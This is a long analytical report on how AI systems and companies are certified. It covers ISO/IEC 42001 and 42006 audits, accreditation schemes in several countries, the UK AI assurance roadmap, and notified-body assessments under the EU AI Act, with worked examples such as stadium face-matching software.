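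The 2014 limit on recognition is the hardest feature to copy for AI. Governments could begin by recognising only AI tests that laboratories in different countries can reproduce. A fixed set of questions is easy to reproduce, but a developer can train its model to answer them. Skilled people trying to break a model's safeguards will often find more flaws, but two teams will rarely find the same ones.

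## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI management

A company can already obtain a certificate for how it manages AI, although experts have not yet agreed on how to test a general-purpose AI model for one. ISO and the IEC published the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. A second stand, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers must be able to do. Among AI-specific certificates, this one has the most complete chain of standards, certifiers and accreditors.

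### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Its main clauses cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, according to *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for extending ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

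Most of the work is assessing risks. The organisation identifies what could go wrong with its AI systems and decides what to do about each risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that it must also carry out an impact assessment if a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. The organisation can choose controls from an annex to the standard, and it records its choices in a "statement of applicability". These controls cover policy, roles, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, transparency and relationships with third parties, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models.

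Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that uses AI to rank job applicants would have to consider whether the system might rank women unfairly low, make someone responsible for that risk, decide how to check for it and keep records of the checks. But the standard doesn't set an acceptable gap between men's and women's rankings. What counts as high or unacceptable risk depends on the organisation's circumstances, its contracts and the law, so two certified companies could set very different limits.

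*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK applied the standard to an AI assistant it had built in-house. The company had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment, and began by mapping the new requirements onto them. It extended its processes for data and cybersecurity, and added metrics for monitoring the assistant. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can therefore reuse much of its paperwork.

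### The audit

India's accreditation body, NABCB, gives certifiers a checklist that lists the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 alongside those of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* lets readers follow an audit from beginning to end.

A client applying for a certificate must specify its scope, disclose whether anyone has advised it on its management system, and say in advance what it won't show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit adequately without this material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. This is a good rule, but it relies on the certifier being willing to delay a fee.

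In stage 1, the auditors study the documents, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the client is ready. The certifier reviews their report before deciding whether to continue and whether the auditors have the right skills.

In stage 2, the auditors find out whether the client does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. At the company that ranks job applicants, they might pick a recent software update and ask for the record of the bias check that the company's procedure requires. They would look at when staff did the check, what the results were and who approved the release, but they wouldn't have to repeat the check.

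Auditors see only a sample of the evidence, and their report has to say so. They classify each failure to meet a requirement as major or minor. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected every major failure, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. If it can't verify the correction of a major failure within six months, it has to repeat stage 2. The people who did the audit can't decide whether to certify the client.

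The certificate lasts three years. Auditors carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each of the first two years and a fuller audit before renewal. The certifier agrees the dates with the client in advance, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP. It may visit unannounced to investigate a complaint or a change at the client, but the rules don't require routine surprise visits.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

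Until July 2025, certifiers had only the general rules to follow. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) describes as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets stricter requirements for auditors. Each auditor needs an education equivalent to a university degree, at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least a year's work related to AI. They must also complete 24 hours of training, and have spent ten days auditing management systems or completed three such audits in the past five years.

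The certifier has to match the audit team to the client, because an auditor who understands image recognition may be poorly suited to auditing a company that detects fraud. Between them, the team members must know about bias, data quality, machine learning, software development and the relevant law. They must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

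Team leaders are supposed to have learned the job from someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people can have met that condition when the standard came out, so until the end of 2027 three information security audits can count instead. For now, a team leader may have much more experience of protecting data than of AI. A year of AI-related work is probably enough to tell whether a company follows a sensible procedure, but less likely to be enough to tell whether its tests of an advanced model were any good. The team can bring in technical experts to help.

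The new standard also widens the ban on advice. A certifier may not consult for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under any name. Its staff can still teach general public courses. The certifier must have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be expensive if a client is one of the world's largest technology companies.

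Certifiers compete on price, and auditors' time is a large part of their cost, so they have an incentive to cut time on site. Gujarat's auditors showed what can happen when the fee doesn't cover the work. The standard's contents page (ISO, 2025) shows that the rules for calculating audit time are in a binding annex, followed by worked examples. A certifier can divide the hours among team members but can't reduce the total, and it must add time to deal with any failures the auditors find.

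A surveillance report must explain how the client resolved earlier failures and describe any significant changes since the last audit. These reports go to the client and normally stay confidential. The client's customers see only the certificate, which must identify the version of the statement of applicability and state that it doesn't authorise labelling products, processes or services.

### How accreditors opened the field

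The Singapore Accreditation Council began accepting applications for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation on 17 February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (September 2025) reported that MHM Advisory had become the first certifier in Canada to gain accreditation for the standard.

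UKAS, the British accreditor, ran a larger pilot. It set up a committee to define a good AI management audit, hired specialists, and watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. By September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing and another 12 were applying. BSI, the British certifier, was the first to succeed. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in November that BSI had gained accreditation from both UKAS and the Dutch accreditor. LRQA, another of the seven, has since announced its UKAS accreditation, and so has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). UKAS has now finished the pilot and handles applications through its ordinary operations team, as its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* explains.

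Accreditors have largely settled on the same rules. The American accreditor ANAB lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers seeking its accreditation, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001*. Members of European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) made ISO/IEC 42006 mandatory across European accreditation in November 2025, according to EA's *Resolutions of the 59th EA General Assembly* (2025).

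Accredited certifiers are hard to count worldwide because each accreditor keeps its own list and some certifiers are on several. JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation* named Intertek SAI Global as the first under the Australian and New Zealand scheme. That scheme had accredited four by September 2026, according to techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026). The British pilot and its second group of applicants together include 19 certifiers, so the world total is probably in the dozens.

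### Whether the certificates are valid abroad

BSI (2026) announced in March that it had added an American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones, partly to give customers in the United States more confidence. BSI went through three assessments for the same standard, which suggests that not all customers treat accreditations as interchangeable.

IAF's *MLA Member List* (2025) describes two degrees of recognition under the worldwide agreement between accreditors. Recognition for a "main scope", such as management system certification in general, means that certificates are "equally reliable", because the certifiers meet the same standard. Recognition for a "sub-scope" means that certificates are "equivalent", because the certified organisations meet the same standard too. AI management is a sub-scope, so an accreditor can have full recognition for management system certification but none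 yet for AI.

ANAB seems to be in that position. In the summer of 2026, its *International Recognition* listed quality, information security and many other kinds of management system, but not AI.

The Asia-Pacific group has gone furthest in opening the sub-scope for AI management. In September 2025, its procedures listed the sub-scope with a note that it would not open until ISO/IEC 42006 was published (APAC, 2025), although ISO had already published that standard in July. APAC had removed the note by the following month. An accreditor applying to join the arrangement must have accredited at least two certifiers in each sub-scope it wants covered, so newcomers will need time to qualify.

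The situation in Europe is less clear. In May 2026, EA agreed to consider four more standards for certifiers and verifiers under its multilateral agreement, including one on privacy management but not ISO/IEC 42006, according to EA's *Resolutions of the 60th General Assembly* (2026). The November vote had already established which standard European accreditors should use for AI management, but it doesn't alone give any accreditor recognition for the sub-scope.

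DAkkS stresses that even full recognition takes effect only where a law or contract refers to the worldwide arrangement. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) suggests that such references specify accreditation by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". A buyer who omits that phrase could end up with an AI certificate from a certifier accredited only for ISO 9001.

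UKAS has also brought accreditors, certifiers, standards bodies and researchers together in the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium. Its chair, Adam Leon Smith, lists mutual recognition of AI certificates and common approaches to testing among its aims. Agreeing on testing could be much harder than recognising certificates, since audits of management systems were already routine before anyone applied them to AI.

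### Certificates without accreditation

About 350 organisations held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by mid-2026, according to NovelVista, a training company. This is a rough estimate drawn from industry compilations, and ISO keeps no official total. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for information security and almost 1.5 million for quality management. Many more organisations say they are taking steps to align with the AI standard (26% in research published by BSI), but alignment doesn't involve an outside audit.

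An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not guarantee that anyone has checked the certifier, because accreditation is voluntary and firms can sell certificates without it. *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* warns of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers. But BSI competes with those providers and gains if customers distrust them, and there is little public evidence of how many poor certificates they have sold.

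With no accreditor to stop it, an unaccredited certifier could write a client's AI policy and then certify it, send an auditor who has never worked with AI, or finish in a day an audit that should take a week under the standard.

Reputable certifiers also begin without accreditation. LRQA launched its ISO/IEC 42001 service in June 2025 (FM Business Daily, *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification*, 2025), several months before UKAS accredited it. Certifiers need a real client before they can gain accreditation, so a certificate issued before accreditation may be sound. A customer can ask which body accredited the certifier, then check that body's list to see whether the accreditation covers AI management. A single public database would make this easier. In October 2025, Global ACI's members agreed in principle to take over one such database, IAF CertSearch (Global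 ACI, *Approved Resolutions*, 2025).

### Reading a certificate

In June 2026, Cedars Digital (2026), a Singapore company that develops AI and sustainability technology, announced that it had received ISO/IEC 42001 certification. SGS issued the certificate and Deloitte advised the company. The rules on impartiality are meant to ensure that different firms do these two jobs.

A customer considering the company's software should first check the certificate's scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certificate to state which activities, products and services it covers at each site. If the scope were "development of sustainability software", the auditors would have looked at how the company builds what it sells. If it were "use of AI in internal operations", the certificate would have little bearing on the software. The announcement's headline would be true in either case. The customer could then ask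 to see the statement of applicability, which would show which controls the company had adopted.

Even with a broad scope, the certificate wouldn't show that the software gives correct answers, because the auditors don't need to test it. If the software ran on another company's model, the auditors would have asked how Cedars Digital chooses and monitors its suppliers, but they wouldn't have audited the supplier. The certificate also wouldn't establish that the product was legal. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about safety and fairness.

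Certifiers' publicity often blurs the distinction between managing AI well and selling a safe product. BSI (2026) announced that WPH Digital, a consultancy in Singapore, had achieved "BSI AI certification", and described the standard as a framework to "ensure the safe, responsible and trustworthy use of AI". When UKAS, which is responsible for holding certifiers to the rules, announced BSI's accreditation, it described the standard as a way of "ensuring that systems are safe". Neither announcement describes a product as certified, so both may be within the rules, but a reader could easily conclude that someone had tested the AI.

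Some researchers have tried to add the missing technical evidence. *CEDAR-42001* attaches a separate diagnosis of the AI system's security to each finding from a management system audit, leaving the finding unchanged. The method is intended for AI that controls physical equipment, and the paper applies it retrospectively to a Cruise robotaxi incident. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has a catalogue of questions for assessing the technical properties of a single AI application. Either would give a customer more information about the product than the certificate does, but would require a second assessment.

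### The case for certifying procedures

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can answer that a product certificate would soon be out of date, because developers update their models, customers find new uses for them, and suppliers change the underlying data or software. A test of one version may not apply to the next, just as a Common Criteria certificate doesn't cover a patched product. A good management system can deal with such changes by requiring staff to repeat tests after an update, reconsider the risks when the company puts a model to a new use, and stop a release if something looks wrong.

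This is a good argument, especially for the many companies that use AI without building it. A bank that buys access to a model can control what employees use it for and how they check the answers, even though it can't examine how the model works inside. Annual surveillance lets auditors ask about every update since their last visit. Under ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers must adapt that surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems.

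Procedures can still miss what matters, as PIP's certified quality system did. Even an honest AI company could write a procedure that requires new tests only after "major" updates, then classify most of its updates as minor. Auditors are supposed to question a risk assessment that doesn't reflect what the company does, but they would need considerable technical knowledge to win an argument about it with the company's engineers.

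Audits are also a year apart, so a developer could release several models between them without its certifier looking at any. Clients must tell their certifier promptly about anything that might affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new managers and major changes to processes, but not the release of a new model.

According to *LAAF*, accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and evidence on adoption is still thin. It will therefore probably take some years to find out whether certified companies have fewer AI failures than similar companies without a certificate.

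### Why Britain started with the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements only for those who audit management systems. Many other firms test models for bias, look for security flaws or review a company's AI policies, and their customers have little basis for choosing between them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for such services and valued it at about £1 billion a year. It also cited research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

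The roadmap compared three ways of improving quality. Professional bodies could certify or register individual auditors. Certifiers could approve particular methods, such as a firm's way of testing for bias. Or UKAS could accredit whole firms. The government left certification of AI products out of the comparison.

Certifying methods would let customers know what they were paying for, and might help British firms sell abroad. But standards for these methods are new, and many firms combine methods differently for each client. The government also worried that a certificate would suggest agreement on best practice where none exists, and make it harder for a firm to improve its methods. It cited the slow, expensive evaluations under the Common Criteria as a warning.

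Accrediting firms faced a similar difficulty. Their services are so varied that one set of requirements for all of them would be hard to write, and there are few standards for accredited firms to certify against. The government thought accredited certification of management systems was probably the most practical version of this option in the near term, and mentioned the UKAS pilot as an early example.

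A recognised professional qualification would let firms show that they employ competent people, and would give newcomers a way into a field that has trouble recruiting. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets out what practitioners in different specialisms should be able to do, offered the government a model. But the government thought a regulated profession would be premature, and planned to begin with a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills.

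Qualifying auditors first makes sense while the methods are unsettled, because a good auditor can adapt to a new kind of system faster than a standards committee can. But an exam needs agreed content, so the lack of standards will also be a problem for qualifying auditors. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that auditors need to understand AI's wider effects on society as well as technical compliance. Reviewing a company's governance requires different strengths from testing its models, so a single qualification could easily be too shallow for one of these jobs.

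Better skills also wouldn't change who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more violations under the trial's new rules, which suggests an auditor's terms of employment matter more than skill or a code of ethics.

### The consortium's first year

The government's promised consortium to build the profession launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for information technology, chairs it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the consortium's three tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from clients. The eventual aim is a professional certificate, probably for AI auditors first.

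The third task may be the most useful. Some audits need only a company's documents, while others require access to the inner workings of a model, which companies are often reluctant to give. If auditors and developers agree in advance on what each type of audit needs, it will be harder for clients to refuse reasonable requests and for auditors to justify reports that sound thorough but are based on very little evidence.

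techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, leads the consortium's advisory group for industry. Its members include companies that build and buy AI, so some of the firms that will pay for audits are helping to decide what auditors can expect from them. Their involvement could make the rules more workable, but it could also make them less demanding.

By the consortium's first autumn, work on all three tasks was under way, according to techUK's *One year on*, the programme for a meeting on 28 September 2026. Britain still had no agreed skills framework for the field and no professional body to enforce standards. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common ways to measure AI performance. The government had promised £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to take applications from the spring, but the September meeting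 was still due to discuss what the fund should prioritise as it opened.

On 18 August 2026, UKAS extended the accreditation of PECB, a body that certifies people, to cover two certificates based on ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) reports that one is for lead auditors and the other for "lead implementers", who help organisations set up an AI management system. A year earlier, the roadmap found that none of the existing certificates for AI assurance skills came from a UKAS-accredited body. An employer can now check that an auditor of AI management has been certified under an accredited scheme, but there is still no British equivalent for the people who test the models.

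## Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to go through a conformity assessment before sale. For some of these systems, a notified body must do the assessment, which covers the AI system as well as the company that built it.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect six days before the first of those dates, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because the standards and the national authorities that are supposed to run the system were late.

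### Which systems need an outside assessor

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) makes that judgement and must document it.

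AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as ranking job applicants | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
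| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and several other regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires |
| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Depends on rules for each sector that the EU has yet to finish |

Most listed uses need only "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality system and documentation and declares that they comply. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants may check its software carefully, but no outsider has to examine it before employers start using it.

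When the police or an immigration or asylum authority will use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Commercial certifiers assess biometric systems for private customers and other public bodies. They have no role in the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, whose outside evaluators work under different arrangements.

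### Assessing a face identification system

Suppose a company sells software that compares faces on a stadium's cameras with photographs of banned supporters, in a country where data protection law allows this. The software counts as remote biometric identification under the Act. Unless the company can fully apply harmonised standards, it must use a notified body, which follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

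The certifier begins with the company's quality system. The company sends its procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover, the technical documentation for each, and a declaration that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. The procedures have to cover design, development, testing, and monitoring once customers are using the software. At the stadium, for example, someone has to collect reports of mistaken matches and decide what to do about them.

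The company applies separately to have the software's technical documentation assessed. Where relevant, it must give the certifier full access to its training, validation and testing data. An assessor could then check whether the same faces appear in the training and test photographs, which would inflate the test results. The certifier can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the company's own tests don't satisfy the certifier, it must run adequate tests itself, a duty that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't have.

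Those tests matter because small error rates add up. If the software wrongly matches one visitor in 10,000, stewards will stop about four innocent people in a crowd of 40,000. If the rate is ten times higher for one ethnic group, most of the people they stop may come from that group, even though the average error rate looks low.

A certifier may examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking the software, shown that they were insufficient, and made a reasoned request. Even then, access is subject to the law on trade secrets. With these conditions, certifiers will probably not examine models very often. Testing from outside will often be enough for a system with one narrow task, but evaluators of secure chips missed Infineon's flaws even though they can routinely read source code.

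If an AI system passes the assessment, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. If it fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. When the training data was unsuitable, the refusal must explain what was wrong with it, and the company has to retrain the system before applying again.

After that, the certifier audits the company periodically to make sure it follows its approved procedures. The certifier can visit the premises where staff design, develop and test the software, and can run more tests. Annex VII sets no minimum frequency for these audits and doesn't mention unannounced visits, which the EU made compulsory for medical devices after the PIP scandal. PIP's trick would also be easier with software, because a company could show auditors one version and install another at the stadium. A careful certifier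 would test a copy taken from a customer.

The company must also tell the certifier about any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The certifier then decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or the change needs a new assessment. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a substantial modification always needs a new assessment, even if the only user is a customer who already has the system. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that goes on learning after sale don't count as a substantial modification if the company determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

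This could work better than a Common Criteria certificate, which covers one version of a product. If the stadium software kept learning from the cameras, the company could describe the expected changes in its original file and set a limit on the error rate. The certificate would remain valid as long as the software changed only in those ways and stayed within the limit. How well this works depends on how wide the limits are, and a certifier has a commercial reason to accept wide limits if its client wants them.

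### How a certifier qualifies

Accreditation is the preferred way for a certifier to show that it is competent to do this work. Neither the EU nor any member state has fixed the accreditation standard for Annex VII assessments, so European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) has recommended ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. EA chose it because Annex VII requires an examination of technical documentation as well as an audit of a quality system.

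A body accredited only to certify management systems therefore can't assume it is qualified, even if it already issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. For some product laws, EA prefers the management system standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, but adds requirements for product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that EA's choices generally suit AI. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* page describes a European technical report that covers how certifiers could apply ISO/IEC 17065 to high-risk systems and identifies gaps in existing schemes.

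The certifier next applies to its national notifying authority for designation. The certifier has to state which kinds of AI it wants to assess, using a list of 22 codes that the 2026 regulation added to the Act. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to biometric uses and eight to types of technology. To assess the stadium software, a certifier would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video.

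The codes make it harder for a certifier to claim competence in AI as a whole, but they divide the field unevenly. Five codes distinguish between kinds of ordinary machine learning, while a single code covers all generative AI. Another covers AI agents along with every other emerging technology. A certifier that understands image generators could hold the same code as one that understands chatbots that give medical advice. The Commission can add codes as the technology develops.

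If the authority approves the application, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through an online system. As of early December 2026, no certifier seems to have announced that it has become a notified body under the AI Act. NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, is the definitive record.

### Accrediting work that nobody has done

Two certifiers have completed at least part of the first step. On 10 March, the German testing and certification company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation body, Raad voor Accreditatie, had accredited it to assess AI biometric systems under the Act, and described itself as the first. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" from the same body. Both accreditations cover remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people into categories by physical or behavioural traits.

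DEKRA added that it was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems. This claim was premature, because an accredited certifier still needs designation before it can issue certificates under the Act. DEKRA did not say whether its accreditation was temporary too.

BSI's label reflects a circular problem. A certifier may need accreditation to be designated, but the accreditor normally wants to watch it work first, and it isn't allowed to do that work until it has been designated. The Raad voor Accreditatie's rules allow it to grant temporary accreditation in such cases after consulting the designating authority.

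The accreditor first does everything it would do in an ordinary assessment except watch the certifier at work. It reads the certifier's procedures and interviews its staff. The certifier also has to provide evidence that its methods give correct and reliable results. For face identification, the certifier could test several programs with known error rates and check whether its measurements match those rates.

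The temporary accreditation lasts one year. In that time, assessors from Raad voor Accreditatie must attend the certifier's first real assessment, review the file at its office and be satisfied that it has corrected any faults. If they are satisfied, the accreditation becomes an ordinary one. If they can't finish in time, it lapses automatically. Under the rules, a certifier with nothing for the assessors to review after six months is considered at high risk of losing its accreditation this way.

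This is a sensible solution to the circular problem. The first client gets its certificate from a body whose work nobody has observed before, but the accreditor watches that assessment closely, which it won't do for most later ones. But the accreditor is also new to the subject and may not know which mistakes to look for.

BSI's one-year temporary accreditation began no later than 24 March 2026, so it will end by 24 March 2027, more than eight months before any biometric provider is legally obliged to have an assessment. When the accreditor granted it, the deadline for providers was still August 2026. BSI now has to obtain its designation and then find a provider willing to go through the procedure early. The article on temporary accreditation mentions no extension. A lapse would result from the timing and would be little indication of BSI's competence, but BSI would presumably have to apply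 again.

Even for ordinary accreditations, the Raad voor Accreditatie removes an activity after the certifier has gone two years without work in it, unless the certifier can prove its competence in another way. Voluntary assessments could help certifiers stay in practice. Accreditation can cover voluntary checks against legal requirements, as long as the certifier claims only to have justified confidence that a product complies with the law, not that it does.

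### The missing standards

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI Act standards in May 2023. The work was unfinished when Jacobs and colleagues completed their article in 2026, and the EU cited the delay again when it postponed the high-risk rules in July. One planned standard, prEN 18285, is meant for the assessments. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, it sets out the phases of an assessment, the evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements, and the roles of the provider and the certifier.

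Without standards, a certifier has to turn the Act's general language into measurable requirements. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, much as the helmet regulation requires "adequate" protection, but for helmets a standard, EN 1078, supplies the test. For the stadium software, one certifier might accept one false match in 10,000 visitors and another might insist on no more than one in 100,000. Because providers can choose their notified body, they would have a reason to go to the more tolerant one.

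Writing these standards is also harder than writing one for helmets. Engineers can estimate how hard a blow a skull will survive, but they have no special authority to decide how many innocent people a camera system may flag, or how equally its errors must fall on different groups. Jacobs and colleagues describe translating fundamental rights into technical requirements as contentious. They also point to a 2025 inquiry in which the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent and inclusive.

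Once the harmonised standards are ready, certifiers will work more consistently but could lose many clients. A biometric provider can assess itself if it fully applies those standards, or the "common specifications" the Commission may write to fill the gap. Part of the market that DEKRA and BSI are preparing for therefore exists only because the standards are late. Some providers will still want an outside certificate to reassure customers, and others will have to get one because the standards don't cover everything their system does.

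### Systems already on sale

The postponement also gives more systems a lasting exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

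The stadium company could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and sell it to private clubs for years without a certificate. This spares companies from certifying old products all at once, which caused much of the backlog in medical devices. But it also gives them a reason to leave a design unchanged. If the company discovered that its software performed badly on some faces and had to replace the model to fix this, only the improved version would need a certificate. Security patches create a similar conflict under the Common Criteria.

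### When the Commission chooses the certifier

The European Union also changed who commissions some assessments. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission.

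The Commission must then entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly. If the notified body does the job badly, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect.

This resembles the arrangement Gujarat adopted after its trial, where factories pay auditors they did not choose. A notified body that wants more of this work has to please the Commission, so it has less reason to be lenient with the provider. But the 2026 regulation doesn't set the fee or pick auditors at random, as Gujarat does, and it doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests. With only a few notified bodies to choose from, the Commission might also find it hard to drop one.

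The change will affect few systems. AI in regulated products mostly stays with national authorities, and biometrics is the only listed use for which the Act can require a notified body. A typical affected company might build an emotion recognition tool on its own model. The stadium company would still choose its own certifier if it trained a specialised face-matching model.

### Examining the product, the organisation or both

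Jacobs and colleagues, the four DAkkS staff, give the most detailed criticism of these procedures, writing in a personal capacity. They mapped every assessment procedure that the Act borrows from product laws and asked whether each would suit a product containing AI.

Legislators chose those procedures based on how dangerous the product is, usually without considering AI. For some products, such as ordinary bicycle helmets, a notified body examines the design and a specimen, and the maker is responsible for the rest. For others, a notified body can rely on an audit of the maker's quality system, which is close to how TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP.

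Jacobs and colleagues argue that assessors need to examine both the company's procedures and the AI system itself. Some systems go on learning after sale, so their performance can drift, and they might become more biased if their own decisions influence the data they learn from. Others are so hard to interpret that a single inspection can't reveal how they will behave in new situations. An assessor therefore needs to know how the company detects and corrects problems. But written procedures show only what the company intends to do, so someone also has to test the system and keep checking it after it goes on sale.

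The original Act added an examination of the AI system's documentation, with tests where necessary, to whatever the product's law required, but it did not add an audit of the quality system. A notified body could therefore approve the AI in a product without finding out how the maker would handle later failures.

In 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment that would have required the audit but removed the rules on examining the documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this only reversed the problem, because where a product's law relied on quality assurance alone, a notified body could approve the AI without testing it.

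The final text of Article 43(3) requires both. It applies the parts of Annex VII on the quality system, the examination of documentation and data, further tests, access to the model and periodic surveillance, and it keeps the rule that a system with unsuitable training data needs retraining. The article by Jacobs and colleagues came out on 17 July 2026, nine days after the EU signed the new regulation, but the journal had accepted it in March. Their objection was correct for both earlier versions, and the final text largely resolves it.

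Other parts of their criticism still stand. Some product laws, such as those for toys, radio equipment and some boats, let a maker avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The final text keeps this option if the maker also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. It states that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't by itself oblige the maker to choose a third-party procedure. On this route, no outsider has to examine the product or the organisation.

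A bigger gap arises when the law covering a product doesn't require third-party assessment, because the AI then isn't high-risk under the Act. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software that helps doctors make decisions in which a mistake could kill. It belongs to the highest risk class for medical devices, but custom-made devices that aren't implants are exempt from third-party assessment. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI therefore don't apply to it either, which Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably didn't intend. The 2026 regulation did not close this gap.

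Borrowing procedures from product law spares makers two assessments of the same product, perhaps with conflicting demands, which the Commission has wanted to avoid since 2020. Self-assessment against a good standard also works for many ordinary products, and requiring a notified body for all of them would make dangerous products wait longer for assessment. These are good reasons to combine assessments, and the final text lets makers add the AI requirements to their existing quality systems. They are weaker reasons for letting the product's law decide whether the AI counts as high-risk, since most of those laws were written before anyone had thought seriously about what AI might do inside the product.

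### The medical certifiers' warning

The medical device sector will be a test of whether there are enough notified bodies, because many devices with AI already need to be assessed by one. A single notified body can check such a device against the medical device rules and the AI Act in one procedure, but it will need to be designated under both laws. Team-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, warned in May 2026 that there might not be enough time for these designations.

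Designation can start only after the EU and the member states adopt the necessary implementing rules, which Team-NB thought might happen in early 2027. That would leave less than two years before August 2028 to designate the certifiers and then have them assess the devices. Team-NB called it unlikely that both steps would be finished in time. It also expected the late standards to complicate each assessment.

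Certifiers would benefit from lighter designation rules, but the slow designation of notified bodies under the 2017 medical device regulation supports their warning. Bodies already designated under that regulation should be quicker to designate for AI, since much of their evidence on independence and management will still be valid. Finding assessors who understand both medicine and machine learning may take longer.

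The 2026 regulation saves certifiers a lot of repetition. Where a product's law provides for it, a certifier can make a single application for designation under that law and the AI Act, and go through one combined assessment. A certifier that works under several product laws has to apply only once for AI, and its AI designation then covers all of them. This broad coverage is in tension with EA's objection to extending competence automatically from one field to another, because knowing how to test the AI in a lift doesn't prepare anyone to test the AI in a scanner. Authorities will have to use the new codes to account for such differences.

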